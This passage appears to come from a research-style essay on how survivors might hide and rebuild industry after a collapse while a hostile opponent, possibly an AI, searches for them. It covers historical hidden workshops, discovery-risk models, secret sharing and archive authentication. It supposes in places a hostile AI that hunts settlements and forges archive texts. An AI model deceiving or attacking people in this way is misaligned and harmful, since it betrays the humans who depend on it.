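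An opponent that had saved old images could use them to find the mines, rivers and factories where people might try to restart industry, though the images couldn't show whether anyone had returned.

Once the satellites have gone, the opponent could still post lookouts on hills to spot smoke by day and lamps at night, pick up transmissions with a radio receiver, and fly a drone with a heat camera for as long as its battery and motors last. These methods cover a small area at a time, so survivors' safety would depend much more on their distance from the opponent. A forge that would be reckless ten kilometres from the opponent's base might be fairly safe 1,000 kilometres away.

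### Palmares and the Great Dismal Swamp

People have lived out of a stronger power's reach for generations, usually in places where soldiers had trouble travelling. Palmares, in north-eastern Brazil, was a federation of settlements founded by people who had escaped slavery. It began in the late sixteenth century with a revolt on a large sugar plantation. Cultural Survival's *Quilombo* gives estimates from the time of 11,000 to 30,000 inhabitants. Those numbers are uncertain because most surviving documents come from outsiders, usually those in charge of destroying such communities.

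The people of Palmares could work iron. In 1645 a Dutch expedition found four smithies in a town of 220 houses. *The Quilombo of Palmares* (Anderson, 1996) quotes the expedition's guess that about 1,500 people lived there, and a later account of the capital, which had more than 1,500 houses and a barrier of iron spikes and concealed pits. This doesn't prove that they smelted ore. They may have reworked metal from the plantations, which they raided for cattle and people, or from the travelling merchants they traded with.

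Colonial forces knew roughly where Palmares was and attacked it many times, so distance and fortifications protected it more than concealment did. It held out for almost a century before a large army destroyed it in 1694–95. Some of its people seem to have escaped even then. According to the University of Illinois, the historian Marc Hertzman found places hundreds of miles away that bore the name of Zumbi, the last leader of Palmares, and a handful have a clear connection to the settlement.

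After Palmares fell, the authorities prevented any community as large from forming again, partly by appointing slave-hunters throughout the colony. Later communities were much smaller. Cultural Survival reports that one historian counted 162 in the gold-mining region of Minas Gerais, where dozens had 100 to 300 people each. They sold gold to local shopkeepers in exchange for food, firearms and ammunition. Police regularly destroyed small camps around the cities, but new ones appeared. Small groups could therefore keep re-forming, but they bought many of their tools and weapons from the society they were hiding from. Maroon groups in Jamaica, by contrast, forced colonial governments to sign treaties.

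The maroons of the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border between Virginia and North Carolina, were harder to find and made much less. Smithsonian magazine's *Deep in the Swamps, Archaeologists Are Finding How Fugitive Slaves Kept Their Freedom* estimates that hundreds and perhaps thousands of people who had escaped slavery lived there. They formed most of the swamp's population from about 1680 until the American Civil War. Slave owners knew that people fled there, and from the 1760s they often mentioned the swamp in newspaper advertisements for runaways, but it was hard to enter. When the archaeologist Dan Sayers and three helpers tried to cut a path with machetes, they covered 200 feet in eight hours.

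Sayers has recovered 3,604 objects from one island in the swamp, and he says everything he has found would fit into a shoe box. The inhabitants built cabins and made most of their belongings from wood and other materials that have since rotted. The swamp had hardly any stone, so they dug up tools that Native Americans had left behind and reshaped them until only stubs remained. Humanities' *The Dismal Swamp* (2017) reports that archaeologists found the first iron tools in soil from around the 1850s. The communities weren't completely cut off before then, since NEH's *The Great Dismal Swamp* lists lead shot, gunflints and pieces of factory-made tobacco pipes among the finds.

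Accounts of how the swamp communities ended differ. Logging companies dug canals that let slave-catchers into the swamp, and Humanities says the trade, conflict and disease that followed broke up the communities. Sayers told Smithsonian magazine that people were thriving on his island right up to the Civil War and probably left afterwards because they were free. He has excavated only 1% of that island, and some historians doubt that the settlements were as large and permanent as he believes. If he is right, people stayed out of reach for about 180 years while making almost nothing from metal. This way of life kept them free, but a society that lived this way permanently would not have recovered from a collapse.

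### The workshops at Užice and Rehovot

Two twentieth-century workshops produced far more. In September 1941 Yugoslav resistance fighters took over a large part of western Serbia, with about a million inhabitants and its centre at Užice. *Uzice Republic 1941*, from the National Museum of Užice, describes how they restarted pre-war factories and ran the railway. The German army had left the town's arms factory intact. According to Jovanovic's *Republic of Uzice*, the communist resistance, known as the Partisans, produced or repaired 21,000 rifles there, along with 2.7 million rifle cartridges and 30,000 hand grenades. Her list doesn't show how many of the rifles were new.

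German aircraft bombed the town, and the Partisans moved the factory several times. They put some of the machines in an underground vault at the national bank. *Partisan Factory for Production of Arms and Ammunition*, another page by the museum, says the factory worked until 22 November, when an explosion killed a whole shift of workers. The museum doesn't give a cause, but Spomenik Database, a website about Yugoslav monuments, says a German bomb hit the bank and set off the ammunition below, killing more than 120 people. German troops attacked three days later and soon retook the town, ending its 67 days of independence.

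Production at Užice was fast, and it took place in territory that everyone knew the Partisans held. They inherited a factory, trained workers and three small hydroelectric plants, and had about 25,000 fighters to defend them. Moving the machines underground hid part of the work from aircraft, but it put many people beside a large store of explosives.

The Ayalon Institute, a bullet factory at Rehovot in British-ruled Palestine, stayed secret for about three years. According to the heritage page *Ayalon Institute*, 45 people worked there from 1945 to 1948, supplying a Jewish underground army from a room the size of a tennis court, eight metres below the surface. ESRA Magazine reports that the group built the plant in about three weeks and used machines from Poland. A working kibbutz, or communal farm, stood above it. The kibbutz's laundry and bakery served the public, including a British camp,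 and J. Weekly reports that newer members didn't know the factory was there.

Reports of the plant's output range from just over 2 million bullets to more than 4 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Unexpected Israel* gives a total of over 2.5 million and a rate of 14,000 a day. That total would take about 180 days at that rate, so the workers probably worked at full speed for only part of the three years. Užice's factory made a similar number in 59 days, but it had many more people and didn't need to stay secret.

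The plant at Rehovot also relied on outside supplies. The managers imported copper by telling the British that they needed it for lipstick cases. Fandom's *Ayalon Institute*, a weak source because amateurs wrote it, adds that the workers smuggled in gunpowder and got their primers, which ignite the powder in a cartridge, from another workshop. The plant never had to be rescued or evacuated. It closed after the founding of Israel, when it no longer needed to be secret, and its equipment went to Tel Aviv.

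Survivors could copy the underground room more easily than the disguise. The kibbutz looked ordinary because the area around it had other farms, laundries and deliveries of metal. After a collapse, a laundry with a steady supply of copper might be the only one for hundreds of kilometres, which would make it easier to notice.

### How many people does industry need?

A factory needs far more specialists and trade than the swamp communities did. Nobody knows the smallest population that could sustain a given level of technology, and the available estimates measure different things. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that settlers on Mars would need with the hours they would have, and calculated that 110 people could survive there. He assumed they would arrive with equipment, and his result depends heavily on how long he assumed each job would take. In 2010 the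 science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed, without a detailed calculation, that maintaining all of today's technology would take between 100 million and a billion people, but survivors could manage without most of today's products.

History can supply upper limits on how many people a technology requires. Britain had roughly eight million people in the 1770s, when its ironmasters learned to bore accurate cylinders for steam engines. A much smaller society might be able to copy that technique from a book, since most British people had no part in inventing it. But a hidden settlement, unlike Britain, could not import what it lacked.

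Very small groups may even lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmania's roughly 4,000 people stopped making bone tools and some other equipment after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because they had too few experts to learn from. Other researchers dispute this, arguing that the Tasmanians may have had less use for those tools and that the link between population size and technology is weak elsewhere. Written instructions would probably slow such losses, though a beginner can't learn everything about ironmaking by reading.

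A calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. Suppose an economy needs *k* different trades, wants *m* people in each so that one death doesn't end the trade, and can spare a share *s* of its population from farming and other basic work. It needs at least *km*/*s* people. With 10 trades, three people in each and a tenth of the population to spare, that is 300 people. With 1,000 trades, it is 30,000. Nobody has a reliable count of the trades needed to make something like a radio from raw materials. Salvaged parts would reduce the population needed, as would people who could do two jobs.

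By this estimate, a few hundred people could support smiths, potters and perhaps a small machine shop. That fits the town in Palmares, where 1,500 people had four smithies. A society that made its own acids, generators and radio parts might need tens of thousands of people. At half a hectare of cropland each, 30,000 people would farm 150 square kilometres, which would be much harder to hide than any of their workshops.

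Survivors could spread out instead, but each additional site gives the opponent another chance to find one. If each site has a 1% chance of discovery in any year, a single site has about a 90% chance of remaining hidden for ten years. With 30 such sites, the chance that all remain hidden is only about 5%, assuming independent discoveries. On average, the opponent would find about three. If every site can feed and equip itself, the other 27 can continue.

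Advanced industry makes it hard to keep sites independent of one another. Sites that each make different parts, as Germany's dispersed aircraft factories did, need regular traffic between them. Carts wear visible tracks, and anyone who follows a cart from one site can find the next.

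## Is it safer to wait, to grow slowly or to grow fast?

A settlement that has stayed hidden while small can stay small and wait for the opponent to weaken, rebuild gradually, or rebuild as fast as it can and hope to become strong before anyone finds it. Slow growth keeps the settlement inconspicuous for longer but gives the opponent more years to search. Nobody has the numbers needed to say which effect is larger, but fairly simple mathematics shows which numbers matter most.

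### Where existing models put the danger

Blanco and colleagues simulate ten futures 200 times each and measure how much of a 1,000-year period a civilisation spends functioning. The share ranges from about 38% to 100% across the futures. The Restoration future starts with a society already rebuilding. On average, it collapses again after about 223 years, goes through roughly 7.5 cycles of collapse and recovery, and functions 57% of the time.

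These simulations assume a fixed yearly chance of an outside shock, and the share of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect on every outcome. That share would matter a great deal if an opponent were watching, because a society that kept more of its technology would be easier to find and more threatening. Blanco and colleagues also count a shorter delay before regrowth as an improvement, but a long delay might save the survivors if the opponent's machines are wearing out.

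The Effective Altruism Forum post *update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* instead models a civilisation that moves between states such as preindustrial, industrial, "future perils" and settled on several worlds. It includes misaligned AI, alongside nuclear weapons, as a technology that a rebuilt society might have, not as something left over from the previous collapse. The industrial state is therefore fairly safe in the model, since by definition a society in it can't yet do itself enough damage to fall back. A hostile agent that survived the collapse would make this period, from the first furnaces to the first modern weapons, one of the most dangerous.

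*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) comes closer to the question of speed. In its basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on a society's level of technology. The risk from each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there, so a society that moves through a dangerous stage twice as fast takes half the risk from it. A society that stops advancing will eventually suffer a catastrophe if any constant risk remains. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37% over 1,000 years and less than 1% over 5,000. The abstract of a later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high."

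The danger they consider comes from a society's own inventions, and nobody is trying to cause the catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden settlement if we replace the catastrophe with discovery by the hostile agent.

### A simple model of being found

Suppose a settlement starts at size 1 and grows at a steady rate *g*, so its size after *t* years is *e*^(*gt*). Size means the scale of everything an observer might notice, including fields, furnaces and people. The yearly discovery rate is *r* at the starting size and rises as size to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, doubling a settlement's size doubles its discovery rate.

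The settlement is trying to become *M* times as large, which takes ln(*M*)/*g* years. Adding up the discovery rate over those years gives the summed risk

*H* = *r*(*M*^*b* − 1) / (*bg*)

and the chance of getting there undiscovered is *e*^(−*H*).

For example, if *r* = 0.1%, *b* = 1 and *M* = 100, the settlement needs about 153 years at 3% growth. *H* is 0.001 × 99 / 0.03 = 3.3, and the chance of staying undiscovered is about 4%. At 10% growth, it needs 46 years, *H* falls to 0.99, and the chance rises to 37%. Under these assumptions, fast growth is much safer because the settlement passes through the same sizes in less than a third of the time.

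Growth of ten per cent a year for 46 years would be extraordinary. China grew almost that fast for about three decades, but it had foreign trade and imported machinery. A population can't grow that fast by births alone, so most of the increase would have to come from each person producing more.

The calculation also assumes that a settlement of size 100 is safe, perhaps because it can defend itself or has spread too widely to destroy. If it isn't safe, it faces a 10% yearly discovery rate from then on and would probably be found within about seven years.

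Half of the summed risk comes from the last doubling, between size 50 and size 100. At 3% growth, that is the last 23 years out of 153. A settlement should therefore save its best concealment, or any push to grow faster, for those years.

The result depends even more on *b* than on speed.

| How the discovery rate changes with size | Chance of success at 3% growth | At 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (*b* = 0) | 86% | 95% |
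| Rises as the square root of size (*b* = 0.5) | 55% | 84% |
| Rises in proportion to size (*b* = 1) | 4% | 37% |
| Rises as the square of size (*b* = 2) | Practically none | Practically none |

A slow settlement that kept *b* at 0.5, for example by putting its workshops indoors and forging scrap instead of smelting ore, would do better than a fast one that let *b* reach 1.

No one has measured *r* or *b* for hidden settlements, but research on how secrets leak gives a rough comparison. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used three exposed scandals to estimate the yearly chance that any one insider would reveal a secret. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, from the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, and the highest was about 245 in a million, from misleading forensic work at the FBI. At the lowest rate, the yearly chance of a leak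 from a village of 245 people would be about 0.1%, the figure assumed for *r* above. At the highest, it would be nearly 6%, and the village would have almost no chance of growing a hundredfold in secret.

In Grimes's formula, the leak rate rises almost in proportion to the number of people while that rate is low, which fits *b* = 1. But he studied leaks by insiders in countries with newspapers and courts, whereas survivors would mostly fear drones and lookouts, and few of them would have reason to pass information to a machine that was trying to kill them. He also used only secrets that came out, which may make leaks look more common than they are, although he deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret to keep his estimates of the leak rate low.

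Grimes's original method multiplied the current leak rate by all the years that had passed. This is wrong for a group of changing size, because the total risk could appear to fall as conspirators died. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with a running total of the rate at each moment, as in the formula for *H*. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same approach to calculate that a secret shared by about 53,000 public health staff would have an even chance of coming out within 171 weeks.

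### When speed doesn't help

Some dangers come from making an advance at all, however long it takes. The first test of a radio transmitter can reveal a settlement to the hostile agent whether the builders spent two years on it or twenty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, separates state risk, which accumulates with time spent at a given level, from step risk, which comes with each advance at any speed. In its main scenario, each makes up half of the total risk.

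If half of the slow settlement's summed risk of 3.3 were step risk, growing at 10% would reduce only the other half. *H* would fall to about 2.1 instead of 0.99, and the chance of success would be about 12% instead of 37%. Survivors could reduce step risk by choosing which steps to take, for instance by listening to radio for decades before transmitting.

The speed of growth can also attract attention. A valley that loses half its forest in five years looks different in every new image, while slow clearing might pass for ordinary farming or fire. If tripling the growth rate also triples the discovery rate at each size, the shorter time spent at each size offsets the higher discovery rate, and speed makes no difference. If the discovery rate rises ninefold, slow growth is safer.

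Animals face a similar trade-off between finding food and avoiding predators. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes the ecologists Gilliam and Fraser's rule that prey should feed wherever the ratio of deaths to food gained is lowest. Young bluegill sunfish, for example, leave open water for shallows with less food when largemouth bass are nearby. *Individuals in food webs* gives a version by Werner and Gilliam that compares the risk of death with growth, which is almost exactly the trade-off in *H*. For survivors, a quieter method is worth using if it cuts the discovery rate by a larger proportion than it cuts growth. For example, forging scrap is much better than smelting if it gives two-thirds of the growth at a quarter of the discovery rate.

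### Several sites instead of one

A settlement growing at 3% has about a 4% chance of success, which is poor, but humanity may need only one settlement to succeed. If ten such settlements each have a 3.7% chance and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.963^10, or about 31%. An even chance would take 19 of them. At 10% growth, two settlements would give a 60% chance.

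Survivors might also get more sites by splitting up. Suppose one settlement divides into ten, each with a tenth of its size and discovery rate. Each part has to grow a thousandfold to reach the same final size, which at 3% growth takes 230 years, 77 more than the undivided settlement would need. The summed risk for each part rises only from 3.30 to 3.33, because nearly all of it comes from the later, larger stages. Splitting up therefore raises the chance that at least one settlement succeeds from about 4% to 31%. This works only if each part can feed itself and keep enough trades alive to grow, which groups of 20 from a village of 200 almost certainly couldn't do.

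The benefit also disappears if finding one site leads the opponent to the rest, as could happen if the settlements shared a list of locations. If the first discovery always exposes all ten, the group faces a summed risk of 33, ten times the 3.3 of a single site. It then has practically no chance of success and is worse off than one settlement that doesn't know of any others.

Most real networks would fall in between. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a way to compare secret networks. It assumes that when an observer finds one member, each member directly linked to that one is exposed with probability *p*. If the network has *n* members and the discovered one has *d* links, the share still hidden averages (*n* − *pd* − 1)/*n*.

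| How ten sites keep in touch, with *p* = 50% | Share still hidden after one discovery |
|---|---|
| No contact | 90% |
| In a ring, each with two neighbours | 80% |
| Through one central site | 85% if an outer site is found, 45% if the centre is |
| Everyone with everyone | 45% |

These figures count only direct links, and a patient opponent could move from each exposed site to the next. The models also include a measure of how easily information travels, because a network that never communicates is very safe but not much use. When links are unlikely to be detected, the best design connects every member to every other. When an observer can intercept communications, a central hub works better, provided that all members are equally likely to be found. But a busy hub would probably be easier to find than the other sites, in which case rings and separate cells are better. Settlements that needed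 to exchange seeds and warnings only once a year could manage with a ring.

### When the opponent's search weakens or improves

So far the opponent's search capacity has stayed constant. It may instead shrink as chips fail and members die, or grow if the opponent can build new machines. Let it change at a yearly rate *c*, negative for decay. The discovery rate after *t* years is then *r* × *e*^((*bg* + *c*)*t*), and the summed risk becomes

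*H* = *r*(*M*^(*b* + *c*/*g*) − 1) / (*bg* + *c*).

Suppose the opponent's ability to search decays by 5% a year, slightly slower than the 6.25% at which hardware failed in the *DumpsterCluster* project. At 3% growth, *bg* + *c* is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. Search capacity shrinks faster than the settlement grows, so the yearly risk falls even as the settlement becomes a hundred times as large. *H* is 0.048, and the chance of success is about 95%. If search capacity instead increases by 5% a year, it is more than 2,000 times as great after the 153 years. *H* is then about 2,700, and there is no realistic chance of success.

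| Change in search capacity each year | Chance of success at 3% growth | At 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | 95% | 84% |
| Falls 1.5% | 55% | 56% |
| Constant | 4% | 37% |
| Rises 5% | None | 0.1% |

Growing slowly becomes safer than growing fast once the opponent decays by more than about 1.5% a year. A fast-growing settlement becomes conspicuous while the opponent can still see well, while a slow one reaches the same size after most of the opponent's sensors have failed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar exception to their result. If the background danger at any given level of technology falls steadily over time for reasons unrelated to growth, accelerating growth can make catastrophe certain where survival was otherwise possible.

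Waiting and then growing fast can be both safer and quicker than growing slowly throughout. Suppose search capacity falls by 5% a year, and a settlement stays at its starting size for 50 years before growing at 10% a year. The wait adds about 0.018 to the summed risk. By the end of the wait, search capacity has fallen to 8% of its original level, so growth that would have added 0.18 if it had started immediately adds only 0.015. The total is 0.033, which gives a 97% chance of success after 96 years. Steady growth of 3% a year would take 153 years and give a 95% chance.

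In this model, if search capacity decays at a rate *δ*, a settlement that stayed small forever would run a total risk of *r*/*δ*. Waiting lowers the overall risk whenever growing now would be riskier than that. In the example, *r*/*δ* is 0.02 and growing now carries a risk of 0.18, so waiting is clearly safer. If search capacity is constant, waiting only adds risk.

Waiting is even worse if search capacity is increasing. If it rose by 5% a year, even a settlement that never grew would have only about a 5% chance of remaining hidden for a century. Growing at 30% a year would give the settlement a 54% chance of reaching a hundred times its size, but it would have to do so in 15 years. Neither hiding nor any plausible rate of growth would protect survivors permanently from an opponent that is getting stronger, so they would need some other way of dealing with it.

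### What a long wait costs

These examples assume that a waiting settlement will be as capable in 50 years as it is today, but skills fade without practice. Blanco and colleagues draw on the distinction between knowing that something is a bicycle and knowing how to ride one. Later generations might not know that a stored manual existed, and even if they found it, they might need years to work out what its instructions mean. A settlement that stopped making iron to hide its smoke, and planned to start again two generations later, would face the same problem.

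Small groups also die out from disease, bad harvests, quarrels and the loss of essential skills. Suppose these dangers add a 1% chance of failure each year to the risk from the opponent. With search capacity still falling by 5% a year, growing at 10% from the start now gives a 53% chance of success. Waiting even one year first lowers that chance, and waiting 50 years lowers it to 37%. Growing slowly, at 3%, gives 21%.

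If the other risks total only 0.2% a year, waiting is worthwhile again, and the best wait is about 28 years. That is short enough for a smith who was 30 at the collapse to teach apprentices before anyone relights a large furnace. The case for waiting therefore depends as much on how healthy and skilled the settlement can stay as on how quickly the opponent's machines break. Settlements could improve their odds by practising with hand forges and model furnaces whose smoke looks like kitchen smoke.

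### Opponents with a threshold, and opponents that learn

An opponent with a high suppression threshold might know about a village for decades and leave it alone. In that case, risk would not rise smoothly. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is trying to build nuclear weapons while a rival monitors its progress imperfectly. If the two reach no deal, the rival attacks only when success seems imminent. It sometimes misjudges the programme's progress, and is either surprised by finished weapons or attacks a programme that was less advanced than it believed.

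Suppose an opponent ignores a settlement below size 20, then has a 5% chance each year of noticing and destroying it until it becomes safe at size 100. At 3% annual growth, the dangerous stage lasts 54 years and the settlement has a 7% chance of surviving it. At 10% growth, the stage lasts 16 years and the chance is 45%. Growth rate below size 20 doesn't affect these chances, so a settlement that took a century to reach size 20 and then grew at 10% would do as well as one that had grown at 10% from the start.

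Survivors could use the safe period to train people, stockpile metal and make parts that look harmless separately. If they could then jump from size 20 to size 40 almost at once, the dangerous stage would shrink to nine years and their chance would rise to 63%. But the threshold would be hard to locate. Survivors who overestimated it would enter the dangerous stage believing they were safe, and the opponent might be watching for stockpiling. Mistaken attacks of the kind Bas and Coe describe would also threaten settlements that did not intend to go further.

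The formulas also treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed, but a clever opponent would learn. After finding a forge beside a stream below a ruined town, it could search similar places first, which would raise the discovery rate for every other settlement that had chosen its site for the same reasons. It might also leave a discovered forge alone and follow the traders who visited it. If it guessed that survivors were waiting for its machines to fail, it could ground most of its drones for twenty years to save the parts, and watch for survivors coming out of hiding.

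Settlements that never communicate can still fail together if they all follow the same plan. If ten groups read the same manual, chose the same kind of valley and lit their furnaces in the same year, an opponent that learned to defeat one could defeat the others the same way. The 31% estimate assumes that the opponent must learn to defeat each group separately, so survivors would have reason to vary their sites, methods and timing even where one choice looked slightly better than the others.

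## How would archives, rebuilding kits and refuges have to change?

People who prepare archives, kits and refuges have to do most of the work before a collapse, when they can't know which opponent survivors will face. They usually try to make an archive easy to find, a machine efficient and a refuge strong, but each of those aims can backfire while an opponent is still active. Signposts to an archive also guide the opponent, workers may be unable to shut down an efficient furnace when a drone appears, and people behind a single strong door can't leave once the opponent is outside it. Nobody appears to have built any of these things with an active opponent in mind, so the closest designs come from libraries, cryptography and Cold War shelters.

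### Archives that survivors can find

An opponent that finds an archive can destroy it or wait there for readers, but it can do more harm by replacing some of the texts with false ones, which are harder for survivors to detect than a burned library. False instructions for a chemical process could kill the people who follow them, and a forged notice that the opponent has gone could bring a whole settlement out of hiding.

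Total secrecy prevents all of this but makes the archive useless if the few people who know its location die. As a compromise, preparers could announce that archives exist and publish a rule for finding them, such as looking under the floors of stone churches, without revealing which churches have one. Survivors might check the three churches within a day's walk, while the opponent would have to check every stone church on the continent. That would be too much for a band of raiders or an AI with few robots, but an AI with thousands of machines could do it.

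Preparers can also divide the contents between public and hidden copies. Instructions for clean water, farming and childbirth can stay public, because every survivor needs them and an opponent that objects only to industry may leave them alone. Instructions for making steel, explosives and radios would go into the hidden copies, along with any information about the opponent.

Many small copies are safer than one large collection. Suppose preparers hide boxes of 20 books around a district, the opponent destroys half of the boxes, and survivors have a 20% chance of finding each remaining box. Each box then has a 10% chance of reaching a reader. With ten boxes, survivors have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and with 30 the chance is about 96%. Twenty books can't replace a technical library, so every box should cover the basics and different boxes should cover different trades. Anyone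 who finds a box should take the books away quickly, in case the opponent found it earlier and left it as bait.

### Splitting a location among several people

Some things, such as a store of machine tools or a complete technical library, are too bulky to copy many times. Preparers could hide a single copy and divide the knowledge of its location among several people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to do this, the (*k*, *n*) threshold scheme, which divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them are enough to reconstruct it, but *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

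The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The preparer picks a random curve whose value at zero is the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on it. If two shares are needed to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line.

Suppose a map has 97 squares numbered 0 to 96, and the store is in square 42. The preparer wants any two of three villages to be able to find it together. She picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 35. Starting from 42, she adds it repeatedly, subtracting 97 whenever the total goes above 96.

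| Village | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 + 35 | 77 |
| B | 77 + 35 − 97 | 15 |
| C | 15 + 35 | 50 |

If A and B meet, they subtract 77 from 15, get −62, and add 97 to recover the random number, 35. They then subtract 35 from A's share, 77, to get 42. An opponent who captures only A's share learns nothing, because for every square on the map, some random number would produce a share of 77. If all three villages meet, they can also detect a false share, since the step from A to B should equal the step from B to C. A real scheme would need a much finer map, because an opponent could search all 97 squares.

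The choice of *k* balances the risk of losing the secret against the risk of leaking it. Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 70% chance of still having their share when survivors need it and a 10% chance of giving it up to the opponent, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that survivors can find the store | Chance that the opponent can |
|---|---|---|
| One person knows the location | 70% | 10% |
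| Five people each know it | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any two of five shares reveal it | 97% | 8% |
| Any three of five reveal it | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five are needed | 17% | 0.001% |

Survivors wouldn't need a computer to split a secret this way. Curr, Sneed and Poelstra (2023), in *codex32*, describe how to split the keys to digital money using pen, paper and lookup tables. Their method allows up to 31 shares and can require from two to nine of them to recover the key. Poelstra (2022), in *Volvelles*, uses rotating paper wheels for a two-of-three split and advises against larger splits because the handwork is tedious. A map reference is much shorter than one of these keys, so splitting it would take less work.

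Librarians and computer scientists who have worked on long-term storage are wary of secrets that have to last for decades. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) avoids them entirely because they tend to leak over time and recovering from a leak is extremely hard. Issuing new shares of the same secret from time to time, as Shamir suggests, partly solves this because an opponent can't combine old shares with new ones. But someone has to distribute the new shares, and they don't help if the opponent has already worked out the location. Splitting the secret therefore suits a store that survivors expect to open within a generation better than one that must wait for centuries.

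### Telling a genuine text from a forgery

Libraries use a system called LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") to preserve electronic journals. In the design by Maniatis and colleagues, each library's computer regularly compares its copy of a journal volume with those held by a random sample of the others. If nearly all of them match its own, it does nothing. If nearly all differ, it fetches a replacement from one of the other computers and checks again. If the result is split, it sets off an alarm so that a person can investigate. In simulations, an attacker who suddenly gained control of a third of the computers and kept attacking raised the chance of a reader seeing a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%.

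Those results depend on a working network and on limits to how fast the attacker can act. But settlements could run a slow version on paper. Once a year, a messenger could take a list of random page numbers to a neighbouring settlement and compare those pages word for word. If a forger had changed 1% of the pages, comparing 300 would expose at least one change about 95% of the time. If the forger had changed a single page of a 1,000-page manual, comparing 300 would expose it only 30% of the time, so people should compare the most dangerous instructions in full.

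If an AI altered a manual before it was printed, every copy would contain the same false instruction, and comparing copies wouldn't reveal it. Preparers could guard against this by including books printed before any AI could have altered them, and survivors could test every recipe on a small scale first.

A digital archive allows a stronger test. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, from Bunnie Studios, explains that a hash turns a file of any length into a short string of symbols that looks completely different if even one digit of the file is changed. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) points out that to prove a document existed before a certain date, someone must use it to cause an event that others can observe. According to *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, the company Surety does this by using The New York Times, which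 libraries around the world keep, to publish a value based on its customers' files. Survivors with an old newspaper, a file and its Surety seal could check the file without contacting anyone.

They would still need a computer to calculate the hash, and a tampered computer could falsely report a match. The checksum in *codex32* is short enough to work out by hand, but it catches only accidental errors, because a forger who knows the rules can write a false text that passes.

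### What to write down about the opponent

Unlike an ordinary archive, an archive for this case should include what people know about the opponent: who or what caused the collapse, what it seems to want, which machines or weapons it uses, and what it depends on, such as a dam or a port. Much of this will be unknown when preparers seal the archive, so they should include blank pages and a standard form for survivors to fill in.

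For each attack, survivors could record the date, the place, what the victims were building, how large it was and what attacked them. They should also record the furnaces that were not attacked, because later readers will need those records to estimate the suppression threshold. Suppose 30 furnaces each ran for a year without an attack. If each had faced a 10% yearly risk, the chance of at least one attack would have been 96%, so the true risk is probably lower.

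The archive should explain how to judge whether the opponent has gone, without giving a verdict. Readers can watch for signs of activity and count the quiet years themselves, but they can't check a statement that the danger ended in a particular year, and an opponent would most like to forge that statement. The archive should also leave out the locations of other archives and settlements, in case the opponent reads it first.

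### Kits that people can mend, stop and carry

A kit for ordinary recovery should produce as much as possible per hour of labor. If attacks continue, ease of repair matters more, so the less productive foot-powered lathe and wooden water wheel are better choices than an electric lathe and a turbine.

Some processes are also easier to interrupt than others. A blast furnace runs day and night for months, and if it cools with iron inside, workers may have to break it open. A bloomery, the small clay furnace that smiths used before blast furnaces, makes one lump of iron in about a day and then goes cold. It wastes more ore and fuel, but its operators can leave within hours and build another elsewhere.

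Stopping and restarting uses more fuel. Suppose a pottery kiln burns two days' worth of fuel to reach working temperature. Heating up then takes about 9% of the fuel if potters keep the kiln at that temperature for 20 days, but half if they keep it there for only two. The two-day runs therefore use about 80% more wood for the same output, and the extra felling could reveal the settlement. Stopping makes most sense when drones come at predictable times or lookouts can give a few hours' warning.

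Moving a workshop takes time and limits how accurate its tools can be. A workshop that spends two weeks of every three months packing, travelling and setting up loses about 15% of its working time. A lathe needs a heavy bed to cut accurately, and a bed light enough for two people to carry will vibrate more. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, explains that safety engineers accept losses like these because they expect their predictions to be wrong, "sacrificing some performance for less vulnerability to failed assumptions." A village with barely enough food may be unable to accept them, so a kit might include an efficient tool for quiet years and plans for a cruder one that people can abandon.

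### Computers simple enough to inspect

Survivors could manage without computers for a long time, but small programmable chips are very useful for controlling generators, pumps and radios. The programmer Virgil Dupras wrote an operating system to preserve the ability to program these chips. He writes in *Collapse OS* that the system should run on improvised machines built from scavenged parts and can copy itself onto another machine without the internet.

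Collapse OS is meant for the years after a community's last modern computer dies, which *Why?* places decades after the global supply chain breaks. It runs on old processors such as the Z80, which has about 9,000 transistors, compared with many millions in a modern one. A person can wire these old chips to a board with simple tools and has a better chance of combining two broken machines into one that works than with modern ones. Dupras, who created the system, expects the supply chain to collapse before 2030, a prediction few others share. He concedes that the system would be useless if the collapse were much milder or much worse than he imagines.

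Collapse OS is designed for repair, but its simplicity would also help against sabotage. After building a laptop from published designs, the engineer Andrew Huang concluded that nobody can practically verify complex hardware, even when its designs are public. Someone could tamper with a chip at the factory or in a warehouse, and the owner of a modern chip would have to destroy it to check it thoroughly. Huang recommends simple machines that let users check the whole device themselves, including the keyboard and screen.

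Huang applied these rules to a communication device called Betrusted. Its owner can hold the keyboard up to a light to see every wire, and can inspect the transistors in its black-and-white screen with a cheap microscope. The processor was harder to make inspectable, so he chose a chip that users can reconfigure, which makes it difficult for an attacker to know where to tamper with it. The device can handle messages and passwords but can't browse the web. Survivors could do even less with a Z80, which can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory.

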